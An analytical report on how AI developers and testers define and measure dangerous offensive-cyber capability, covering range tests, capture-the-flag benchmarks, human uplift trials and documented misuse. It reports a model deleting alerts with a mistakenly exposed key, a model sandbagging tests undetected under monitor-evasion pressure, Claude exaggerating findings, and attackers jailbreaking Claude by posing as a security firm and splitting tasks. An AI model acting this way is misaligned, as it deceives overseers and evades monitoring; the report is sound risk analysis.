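A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. (The newer Mythos Preview also completed AISI's other range, which includes industrial controls.) Under the simple formula, 3 completions in 10 would correspond to a reliability of about 96% at each step, and 6 in 10 to about 98%. The models could retry, so these percentages are illustrations rather than measurements, but they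 show how a small improvement in reliability could double the number of completed attacks. With only ten attempts each, luck could also account for some of the difference.

AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The models were still making progress when they reached the limit, so a richer or more patient attacker would probably do better. The missing defences matter more than the token limit. "The Last Ones" had no people defending it and no defensive software, and the test did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. In the terms used above, *c* was zero. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but said it couldn't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

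On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a harder range, "Zero Energy", which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections, automated protection on its machines, and no planted route through it. The models had to gain administrative control of the research section. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

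These attempts required both kinds of ability. With no prepared route to follow, the models had to form theories about how the protected services worked, test them, and build or repair their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. An attacker can get by with known tricks and persistence against a weak network, but attacking a strong one involves some steps that are research, and a model can't complete the operation without the scarce skill. Developers who include a "hardened" target in their definition of a complete attack therefore also require much of the component ability, even if they don't mention it.

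The result has major limitations. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' main security features because it didn't work well in the simulation. Most importantly, nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees.

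The value of *c* in a well-run organisation is therefore still unknown, and it depends on speed as well as stealth. The FBI found that ARTEX is noisy, which ought to help defenders. But some attackers who used it went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, which leaves defenders little time to respond. At the British Library, almost an hour passed between the first automatic block and the alert to the security manager.

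AISI's range results also don't settle the argument about single skills, because AISI didn't measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker. A model that failed at step 20 of a range might still be very useful to someone who could do step 20 himself.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

A real campaign had already mixed human and machine work in this way. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002, had used Anthropic's Claude Code programming tool to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September and spent ten days investigating and disrupting it. HSToday's *Chinese State Hackers Weaponized AI to Launch Dozens of Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people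 stepped in at four to six critical decision points for each target.

By Anthropic's account, Claude did the reconnaissance, wrote exploit code, collected login details, moved through networks and copied data. People approved the move from reconnaissance to active exploitation, authorised the use of stolen logins to go further into a network, and decided what data to take. Across about 30 targets, that comes to roughly 120 to 180 human decisions. This is a small number for a campaign of this size, but a definition that requires an attack "without human intervention" would still exclude it.

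The percentage is hard to interpret. If it counts actions, a model that sends thousands of routine requests will account for most of them, even if a few human decisions determined whether the attack worked. Suppose a person spends ten minutes choosing which stolen login to use and a model then spends two hours searching files with it. The model has done over 90% of the work by time, but it might have got nowhere without the person. An estimate of how far the group would have got without Claude would be more useful, but the 80% to 90% figure doesn't provide one.

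Several outside security researchers criticized the report because Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let other defenders check its account, and some questioned whether the campaign went much beyond what attackers could already automate with existing tools. Anthropic had commercial reasons to present its model as powerful, although it also had reasons not to advertise that spies were using it. The company acknowledged that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or claimed to have obtained logins that didn't work. The people in the campaign were therefore probably doing more than giving permission, because somebody had to check whether each step had succeeded before the next one could begin. A fully automatic chain would have been most likely to fail at that point.

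The campaign matters for the definition even if Claude's actual share of the work was well below 80%. A definition that requires full automation would exclude it, although it had many of the features that make automation worrying. The Frontier Model Forum notes that most frameworks count attacks that are fully "or mostly" automated, so those frameworks would probably include it. A definition limited to zero-days might also exclude it, since the account describes Claude writing exploit code but doesn't claim that any of the flaws were new.

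The attackers got past Claude's safeguards partly by telling the model that it worked for a legitimate security company and by splitting the operation into small jobs that looked like ordinary security work. The purpose became clear only from the whole sequence of jobs. So even a developer who cares mainly about individual skills has to watch whole operations to catch people who misuse those skills.

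### Looking for the expensive part

Rodriguez and colleagues take a middle position. They examine the complete attack to identify which parts have been hard enough to hold attackers back. On their view, a model is dangerous to the extent that it makes those parts easier, even if it can't carry out the whole attack. Being good at something that was already easy adds little to the danger.

The researchers first chose seven typical kinds of attack, such as phishing, malware and zero-day attacks, drawing on records of past incidents and more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks. They divided an attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective, then looked for the bottlenecks and chose tests aimed at them. The last step is to estimate how much a model reduces the cost of each phase. They compare this to measuring inflation, where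 statisticians track the price of a fixed basket of goods.

To find the bottlenecks, the researchers asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would take to repeat thirteen very damaging attacks, including the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid and the 2017 WannaCry ransomware. For each phase, the experts estimated the days of work and other expenses for a Google security specialist of average skill working without AI. The researchers converted the days into money at $500,000 a year and counted any phase that made up at least 10% of the total cost as a bottleneck.

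| Phase | Average share of an attack's cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing the malware or exploit) | 36% | 9 of 13 |
| Reconnaissance | 19% | 7 of 13 |
| Actions on objectives (stealing or destroying) | 18% | 5 of 13 |
| Exploitation | 10% | 4 of 13 |
| Delivery | 8% | 4 of 13 |
| Command and control (directing the compromised machines) | 6% | 3 of 13 |
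| Installation | 3% | 2 of 13 |

These figures partly support the component argument, because preparing the weapon was by far the most expensive phase. But if a model made that phase free and changed nothing else, the average attack would still cost 64% of what it did before. To make the average attack ten times cheaper, a model would have to help with nearly every phase. In large data breaches, the bottlenecks were spread more evenly, so no single skill would make as much difference.

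Reconnaissance came second, although developers tend to treat it as minor. Microsoft's thresholds, for example, put partial automation of "generic target identification" at Medium and novel zero-day exploits at High. Microsoft may be right that a model that only helps choose targets is less dangerous. But careful research on a well-defended target can take weeks of skilled work, and a definition based on exploits would exclude a model that did it in an afternoon.

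The estimates are fairly shaky. They come from ten people at one company, and for six of the thirteen attacks only one expert made the original estimate. One unusual case can change the averages a great deal. Without SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage campaign, the mean cost of the final phase falls from $525,000 to $16,500. The choice of an imaginary Google specialist probably matters most, because it puts a price on skills that many criminals can't buy. A gang with nobody who can write an exploit can't carry out a phase estimated at 36% of its budget, so a model that removes that obstacle may be worth far more to the gang than the cost figures imply.

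The method is still useful as long as analysts repeat it for each kind of attacker and keep it up to date. A state agency that already employs exploit writers may be short of people to run operations, while a small gang may be short of exploit writers. Bottlenecks also change over time. If models make exploits much easier to write, more of the remaining work will lie in reconnaissance or avoiding detection, and a model that helps with those will matter more than it did before. OpenAI based its High threshold on the removal of "existing bottlenecks" but did not list what they were in April 2025. Without that list, people outside the company can't easily tell whether a particular model has removed one.

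## How have the available tests shaped the definition?

OpenAI came closest to listing the bottlenecks in November 2025, in the safety report for its model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It wrote that it had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. By its own account, OpenAI identified these dangerous skills first and then chose a test for each.

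The tests still changed what the definition meant. Under the wording of High, a model qualifies if it automates either whole operations or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. But OpenAI also wrote that a model must excel on all three tests before it can count as High, so in practice it needs both abilities. A model that was excellent at finding and exploiting flaws but could not navigate a simulated network would meet the written definition and fail the tests.

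### The rule that a danger must be measurable

One of OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a danger is that it must be measurable, meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". Some dangers that don't meet the criteria become "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting High or Critical levels.

The rule is sensible, since a threshold that nobody can test for is hard to enforce, but it could lead a developer to define a danger by the parts that are easy to test. One of OpenAI's research categories is "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing it, including deceiving people where the attack requires it. This overlaps with the High level for cybersecurity, which already covers automated end-to-end operations. OpenAI probably separated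 the two because a simulated network can test the technical part of an attack, while it had no comparable test for weeks of independent work that includes fooling employees.

OpenAI may also have used the word "automating" in its High threshold because automation is easier to test. According to the Frontier Model Forum, almost all cyber thresholds focus on uplift, which is best measured in a controlled trial with human participants. Such trials are slow, whereas a developer can test automation by running the model alone overnight, and can repeat the test for the next release. OpenAI said in its framework that frequent releases call for tests that scale. It didn't say that this need influenced the wording of High, and automation is worrying in its own right.

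### How a capture-the-flag test works

OpenAI built its main capture-the-flag (CTF) set from public competition challenges. They include breaking codes, taking programs apart to see how they work, and breaking into prepared servers to retrieve a hidden string, or flag. An in-house expert sorted the challenges by difficulty, and those rated professional require at least two linked steps. The model works on a Linux computer with common hacking tools installed.

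This format suited early testing. The challenges run on isolated machines, so they harm nobody. Each has one right answer, so a computer can mark it. Developers can also add harder challenges as models improve.

The scoring method affects what the result means. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12, which is roughly the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its pass@12 score is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹². A model that solved each challenge on 11% of its attempts would score about 75%. Pass@12 is a reasonable test of whether a model can do something at all. It suits an attacker studying a copy of a program on their own machine, where failures have no consequences, but it is a poor guide to an attack on a live network, where failed attempts might alert someone.

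OpenAI therefore used CVE-Bench, a public set of real vulnerabilities in web applications, to represent consistency, and scored it by how often single attempts succeed. OpenAI's experts consider these vulnerabilities fairly straightforward, and the company acknowledges that flaws in web applications matter less to attackers than flaws in operating systems.

Capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges leave out much of what makes an attack dangerous. The examiner chooses the target, the model doesn't have to hide, and nobody tries to stop it. The challenges also omit most of the work of a long campaign, including phishing and false identities. Retrieving a flag has no consequences, so a score doesn't show how much damage the same skill would do elsewhere.

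Just being told what to look for is a large advantage for a model. In one of OpenAI's simulated networks, the model has to notice that a server is running a modified program, find a copy and work out how to exploit it. A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge would have told the model at the outset to examine the program. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that earlier models had succeeded only when testers supplied key technical details, while GPT-5.3-Codex did it unaided.

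A test that accepts only one solution can also miss real ability. In another of the simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alarms and was locked out of the task. It then found a key that the testers had left exposed by mistake, used it to delete the alerts, and retrieved the flag. OpenAI called this realistic but unintended, and fixed the mistake. ExploitGym, a later test, gives no credit for an exploit that uses a flaw other than the intended one. This rule makes sense for measuring a particular skill, but an attacker who breaks in through a different flaw still has access to the system.

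### When the scores stopped separating models

The score rose from 27% for GPT-5 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in three months. The table shows results on OpenAI's three tests from that point on, and the simulated-network scores all cover the same 15 scenarios. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts.

| Model | Professional CTFs | CVE-Bench | Simulated networks |
|---|---|---|---|
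| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 27% | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 76% | Below the level required for High | 60% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Higher scores no longer reported in the text | 87% | 53% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Level with GPT-5.2-Codex | 90% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | At the ceiling | Slightly higher | 93% |

The early rise, in which the score on one set of puzzles nearly tripled, looks less dramatic beside the results from Irregular, which ran its own challenges on the same models. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 9 of Irregular's 17 medium challenges and none of its 6 hard ones, slightly fewer than GPT-5 had. The set-up probably explains part of the difference, because OpenAI credited much of its improvement to the model's ability to keep working after filling its working memory, and Irregular hadn't made full use of that feature.

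By February 2026, OpenAI's newest model and the one before it scored about the same on the CTF set, although their results on the simulated networks differed widely. In April, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 had "saturated" the set, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to show further progress, and it did not run the test on the more powerful GPT-5.5 Pro. In September, OpenAI announced in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it had retired both CVE-Bench and the CTF set, on which a model had scored 27% about a year earlier.

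OpenAI also relied on CVE-Bench more than the test's precision justified. It said that GPT-5.2-Codex had lacked the consistency required for High, and it used CVE-Bench to test consistency. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so if it tested both models the same way, the difference was about three successes out of 102 attempts, which could easily be due to chance. OpenAI also considered other evidence, including tests on simulated networks, which showed a much larger difference.

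Independent testers also found scores near the maximum. AISI gave GPT-5.5 five attempts at each of its expert-level tasks, and the model solved 90.5% of them, with a margin of error of almost 13 percentage points. The model solved every easier task.

Tests based on real vulnerabilities could distinguish between models for longer if they required a working exploit. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* gives scores on CyberGym, a public test that uses real flaws in open-source software. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, Anthropic's Mythos 5 83.8%, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work, 85.6%. The gap between GPT-5.5 and the Cyber version was wider on ExploitGym, where the model is told about a flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. GPT-5.5 scored about 26% on that test and the Cyber version 39.5%.

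OpenAI had good reason to worry that Astra had seen ExploitBench's vulnerabilities in training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it was given, then remembered a different published one in the same software and used that to get full control. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze, reports that Astra's score fell from 100% to 39% on the version that OpenAI rebuilt with recent vulnerabilities. The drop probably overstates the effect of memory. The 100% comes from a scoring system that gives partial credit, while OpenAI describes the results on the newer set in terms of full success. The newer vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit.

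Progress has been much more uneven than these scores suggest. On Irregular's tests of separate skills, OpenAI's models now succeed every time at exploiting vulnerabilities and at simulated network attacks. On evasion (getting past monitoring and other defences), GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 53% in February and Astra 52% in September. Irregular may not have used the same challenges each time, but there is no sign of the rapid improvement seen in other skills. A developer that judged danger by CTFs would have tracked the skills that were improving fastest and missed the lack of progress in evasion.

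Comparing developers is even harder. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine benchmarks that its members cite, but seven of them are cited by only one company each. The other two are Cybench, a public set of CTF challenges, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests ordinary software repair. Two companies could therefore adopt identically worded thresholds and reach different conclusions about the same model.

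### Measuring the length of a task

AISI has tried to replace the percentage score with a measure that models won't max out as quickly. Its cyber time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need rather than how long the model takes. AISI estimates a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which means that the model would succeed four times out of five at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

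To estimate the horizon, AISI gives each task a human completion time. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. It then runs the models and uses their success rates on short and long tasks to estimate the task length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time. AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep the results comparable over time.

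In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. A 16-minute horizon would grow in a year to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and to more than an hour and a half at the faster one. By May, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had well exceeded both trends. AISI said it couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

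Other measurements support rapid growth but not an exact rate. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals and used a 50% success rate. Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, so the estimate depends heavily on where the trend line begins. AISI's own estimate varies only between 4.1 and 5 months when any single model from before Mythos Preview is left out.

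AISI's tasks are also nearly too easy to measure the models' time horizons. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit. Without that limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon, so it can measure one only by restricting how many tokens they use.

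A longer time horizon is evidence of autonomy, which matters to any definition based on whole operations, but it is weaker evidence of potential harm. An expert might need ten hours to solve a puzzle that is useless to criminals and ten minutes to log in with a stolen password. None of the thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum collected mentions hours, and AISI says its trend doesn't show when a model will reach any particular threshold.

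### What a pass or a failure proves

Most of the published criticism of these tests comes from the organisations that run them. OpenAI's simulated networks, like AISI's, lack real defences, which would make the results too alarming. Token limits and simple software tools have the opposite effect. Irregular judged in April that GPT-5.5 might remove some bottlenecks for attackers, but that weak operational security (roughly, the ability to avoid detection) limited its real-world use.

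OpenAI calls the pass marks on its tests "canary thresholds" because it uses the tests to rule danger out rather than to establish it. A model that misses any one of them is probably not dangerous enough to be rated High, while a model that meets them all might be.

Some invented numbers show why this can work. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, that a dangerous model passes the test 95% of the time, and that a harmless one passes 40% of the time. Failing the test lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about 2%, while passing raises it only to about 37%. A failure is much more informative than a pass, as OpenAI says.

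Failing the tests is reassuring only if dangerous models would almost always pass them, and there are two reasons to doubt that they would. First, OpenAI inferred the necessary skills from human attacks. A model that could only use stolen passwords and old flaws, but could do so against thousands of firms at once, might do great damage and still fail the CTFs. Second, a model might fail on purpose. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. This doesn't cast doubt on Astra's rating, because OpenAI set up those experiments to provoke the behaviour and Astra did very well on its cyber tests, but it does make a future model's failure less reassuring.

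When every new model passes, the test stops ruling anything out. In the example, if harmless models pass as often as dangerous ones, a pass leaves the chance of danger at 20%, where it started. The developer can then treat the model as dangerous as a precaution or find a harder test. OpenAI took the first option with GPT-5.3-Codex. The model passed all three tests, and OpenAI treated it as High because it could not rule that level out. But it solved none of the whole-attack scenarios in Irregular's CyScenarioBench. If OpenAI had also considered a pass on that benchmark necessary for High, it could have ruled High out. The model's rating therefore depended on which tests OpenAI considered necessary, as well as on what the model could do.

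OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group had anticipated part of this problem in November 2025, when it recommended harder cyber tests. It also suggested considering ways to evaluate cyber harm besides the two routes in the framework, which implies that the definition might be too narrow.

For the Critical level, OpenAI moved to tests that much more closely resemble the danger. In April 2026, it gave GPT-5.5 widely used, well-protected software to attack. The model worked for days and found promising flaws, but couldn't turn them into a complete exploit, mostly because it was poor at judging which ones were worth pursuing. In September, Astra succeeded, breaking into a browser after 29 hours. Experts, who were not allowed to give it any ideas, then realised that the test version lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to break into the official release.

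Passing tests like these proves much more than retrieving a flag, which only suggests that a model might be able to attack real software. Astra had broken into a real browser, on a test machine. But Irregular reported in the same month that Astra had made no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. Both findings can be true if the testers chose different targets or gave the model different resources, but they show that the people who set up a test partly decide what the words in the threshold mean.

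Whole attacks are harder to test this way. OpenAI can install a browser on its own machine and let a model attack it, but it can't reproduce a bank with its staff, habits and twenty years of forgotten servers. It could ask a real bank for permission, as penetration testers do, but few banks would want an experimental model on their network. Developers will therefore usually get evidence about exploits first, and they are more likely to recognise a dangerous model by the exploits it writes than by the operations it can run, even if the operations are the greater danger.

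## Whose attacks count: those of novices, criminals or states?

Most cyber tests run a model by itself, so the results don't show which attackers the model would help. A model that explains how to install hacking tools is useful to a beginner but not to a professional. A professional might gain a lot from a model that suggests ten possible flaws and is wrong about eight, because professionals can tell which two are real, whereas a beginner probably can't.

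Helping novices adds attackers, since people who wanted to break into a system but didn't know how can now do it. Helping experts, such as hackers at intelligence agencies, raises the limit of what anyone can do. Skilled criminals fall between the two, and probably cause most of the financial losses from break-ins today. Gangs like Rhysida already know how to get into an ordinary organisation and demand money, so they are more likely to be short of time and staff than of knowledge.

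### Which group would add the most harm?

Some invented numbers show why the answer isn't obvious. Suppose a new model helps all three groups and each group makes as many attempts as before.

| Attackers | Attempts a year | Success rate without and with the model | Loss per success | Added loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 100,000 | 0.1% and 1% | $20,000 | $18 million |
| Skilled criminals | 2,000 | 20% and 25% | $1 million | $100 million |
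| State teams | 50 | 60% and 66% | $20 million | $60 million |

The novices succeed ten times as often as before but add the least harm. That changes if the model lets them carry out attacks that only experts could manage before. In the example, 1,000 novices a year succeed with the model's help. If just one of them caused $1 billion of damage, it would outweigh all the added losses in the table. So a developer worried about novices needs to know whether they are getting better at small attacks or becoming able to carry out severe ones. (Money is also a poor measure of what states do, since much of it is spying.)

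### Whom the thresholds cover

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) had one level for models that could enable "an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks", such as those that disrupt critical national infrastructure. A separate level covered models that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations. Google DeepMind reasoned that people with limited expertise could already carry out such attacks, but that automation would make them much cheaper.

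The amateur level would not have covered a model that made skilled gangs far more dangerous but that no amateur could use well. The current version's cyber level covers any attacker, so it would include such a model. Google's cyber entry now mentions states only as possible thieves of a model that greatly assists cyberattacks.

Google and OpenAI still specify the attacker for biological weapons, though not for cyber. The "novice" in OpenAI's High level for biology is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and a model can reach the Critical level by helping an expert develop a dangerous new threat. Anthropic also graded its weapons thresholds by attacker in version 2.2 of its policy, which had one level for help to people with basic technical backgrounds and a higher one for help to state programmes with moderate resources.

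Neither Google nor OpenAI explains why it treats cyber differently. One plausible reason is that very few people can make a biological weapon, so each additional person who can is a new danger. Cybercrime already has many capable attackers, and less capable ones can buy what they need in a market that includes ransomware for rent.

But a threshold that doesn't specify the attacker gives researchers no guidance on whom to recruit for an uplift trial. The right safeguards also depend on the attacker. Refusals and account bans may be enough to discourage a curious teenager, but an intelligence agency can open new accounts, divide its requests into harmless-looking pieces or try to steal the model.

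OpenAI distinguishes between people when it decides who gets access. Its *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposed access tiers based on a user's identity, purpose, security and usefulness to defence. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber only to a small group of vetted customers, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. Vetting users this way separates defenders from everyone else, but it doesn't require OpenAI to decide which attackers worry it most.

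### Uplift compared with what?

Taken literally, OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools, which its cyber levels don't mention, differs from Google's baseline of a world without generative AI, though the two sound almost the same. In 2026, Google's baseline still includes that year's ordinary hacking software, while OpenAI's excludes anything that appeared after 2021.

Both baselines leave out recent AI models. A baseline that included them would move each year and could hide a large change. Suppose that 10% of novices can complete a given attack with 2021 tools, and that each year's new model raises the figure by 10 percentage points.

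| Year | Novices who succeed | Uplift over 2021 tools | Uplift over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20% | 10 points | 10 points |
| 2024 | 30% | 20 points | 10 points |
| 2025 | 40% | 30 points | 10 points |
| 2026 | 50% | 40 points | 10 points |

If a developer set its threshold at 25 points, the 2025 model would cross it under the fixed baseline, but no model would under the moving baseline, even though novices would succeed five times as often as they did in 2021.

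There is still a case for the moving baseline, since a developer deciding whether to release a model reasonably wants to know what that decision would change. But every developer can reason this way, and their small contributions add up. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) describes an operator who connected more than ten AI models to tools for scanning and exploitation. The security company Acronis linked the operation to activity involving emergency services and government systems in Taiwan, universities in Thailand and the collection of telephone data in Mexico. Losing all of the models might have hindered the operator a great deal, even if losing any one of them might have made little difference.

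A fixed baseline is also becoming hard to reproduce. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests in chemistry and biology, warns that search engines now include AI, so a control group meant to work without AI may get its help anyway. Participants may also consult a chatbot at home between sessions. Both would improve the control group's results and make the uplift look smaller. Some researchers therefore limit the control group to "2023 level online resources". Cyber trials face the same difficulty in keeping AI out of the control group.

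*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) describes a way to estimate uplift without recruiting a control group. The researchers first estimate the risk when attackers use little or no AI, drawing on past attacks, threat intelligence and expert review. They then use models' scores on benchmarks such as Cybench to estimate how each part of the risk changes. For one scenario, they asked cybersecurity experts to make these estimates, with confidence intervals. The method can keep an old baseline indefinitely, but its estimates of uplift are judgements about what attackers would do rather than observations of people attempting attacks.

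### Trials with people

Few controlled studies have compared people attempting cyberattacks with and without AI. The most direct evidence comes from *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial that the research organisation RAND ran for AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted challenges that involved operating in networks, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half of them had AI tools, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

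The challenges formed three complete attack chains. Among novices, the completion rate for the easiest chain was 18 percentage points higher with access to AI; among technical participants, it was 5 points higher. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The uplift estimates for completing a chain were generally not statistically significant, so chance could account for them.

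The 18-point gain is an imprecise estimate because the groups were small. If novices made up half of the participants, RAND compared roughly 40 people with AI to 40 without, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about zero to almost 40 points. The trial therefore leaves open both a negligible effect on novices and a large one.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think the AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every step. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, although these differences weren't significant either. Safeguards also led to refusals for half of the people with AI, and 40% of them had to follow up at least three times. Criminals using a model with weaker safeguards might have gained more.

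RAND's results were soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running the newer Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The models solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and the researchers did little except deal with stalled processes. In 2025, people had struggled with the harder challenges for up to eight hours, even with a chatbot to help.

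No novices took part in this second study. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same, which seems reasonable for these challenges. If so, the uplift on the harder chains would be close to 100 percentage points for both novices and technical users, because almost none of them could complete those chains before. A threshold that distinguishes novices from more skilled attackers means much less once the model does nearly all the work. But the challenges had no active defenders, and an attacker's skill may still matter when someone is trying to stop the attack.

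Evidence from a large competition points the other way. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports results from 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. Elite teams with AI completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks as those without it, compared with up to 1.4 times across all teams. Less-skilled teams had weaker results. The organiser, Hack The Box, concluded that the advantage depends on people who can direct agents and check their output.

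This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Human-only teams and AI teams registered separately, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, so the teams that used AI may have differed in other ways. An elite team that has already built good AI tools is probably unusual even among its peers. Hack The Box also sells cybersecurity training, which gives it an interest in finding that skilled people still matter.

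Other research has looked at smaller parts of the work. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) summarises an experiment in reverse engineering, or taking a program apart to see how it works. With AI, the 24 novices understood about twice as much of the code and reached the level of the 24 experts, who gained little. Finding vulnerabilities was the worst use of the AI, because its false alarms damaged people's trust and performance. AI could therefore help novices catch up with experts at reading a program without helping them as much to attack it. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed only one novice, too few to estimate an average effect.

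*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) analysed 2,299 chat messages from a live contest to see, among other things, whether the player or the AI decided what to do next. That difference may help explain why the studies disagree about who gains most. A chatbot's explanations mainly help people who know little. An agent that often goes wrong needs a skilled person to direct it, while one that rarely goes wrong needs little direction. The studies used different tasks and models, so this explanation is only a guess.

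### What attackers have done with AI

Records of real misuse include people who could not be recruited for a trial. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and extort money, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. The criminal used Claude to help break into networks, choose which data to take and decide how much to demand. Anthropic concluded that one person with AI could have the impact of a criminal team.

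This person seems to have been a skilled criminal who used AI in place of hired accomplices, not a novice. Anthropic (2025) calls the criminal "sophisticated" in its summary of the case, and the full account describes written instructions telling Claude which methods the criminal preferred.

A ransomware seller in the UK seems closer to the novice that people worry about. The seller offered ransomware packages for $400 to $1,200, but Anthropic believed they couldn't write the encryption or solve technical problems without Claude. If that is right, Claude's help to one novice also reached every customer. But Anthropic seems to have judged the seller's ability largely from requests for help, and competent programmers also ask AI to do things they could do themselves. The same report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who knew Windows well and still relied heavily on Claude to write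 the code.

Attackers who work for states aren't always experts either. Anthropic described an actor, probably Chinese and with expertise in several kinds of system, who used Claude against Vietnamese targets over nine months and appeared to have compromised major telecommunications companies. By contrast, North Korean workers who had obtained remote jobs at technology companies apparently couldn't write basic code without Claude. OpenAI's "novice" describes attackers' skill, while Google's "low to medium resourced" describes their resources. The North Korean workers, who had a government behind them, show that attackers can have resources but few technical skills.

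By 2026, AI was doing more of the work for both states and criminals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Firma Anthropic* reports that one group, whose methods matched those of the Russian group Midnight Blizzard, attacked Ukrainian government, military and diplomatic targets. The group had built a system that rewrote its malware whenever security software recognised it. Hindustan Times' *Phishing, weapons and spying* describes a criminal case in which attackers broke into a software provider and, in about 34 hours, took data belonging to about 200 of its customers and more than 2,100 sets of login tokens. AI agents did nearly all of the work.

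None of these attacks used Anthropic's most capable models. This fits OpenAI's statement in April 2026 that criminals don't need the most advanced models to do real harm and can get useful help from mid-tier ones. A threshold that only the best models reach may therefore come too late to address what skilled criminals can already do with weaker ones.

The cases are a poor guide to how common each kind of attacker is. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones and says they aren't typical. It also sees only what happens on its own services, and the most careful attackers are presumably the hardest to catch. A separate analysis by Anthropic covers 832 banned accounts, but includes only those for which it had enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques.

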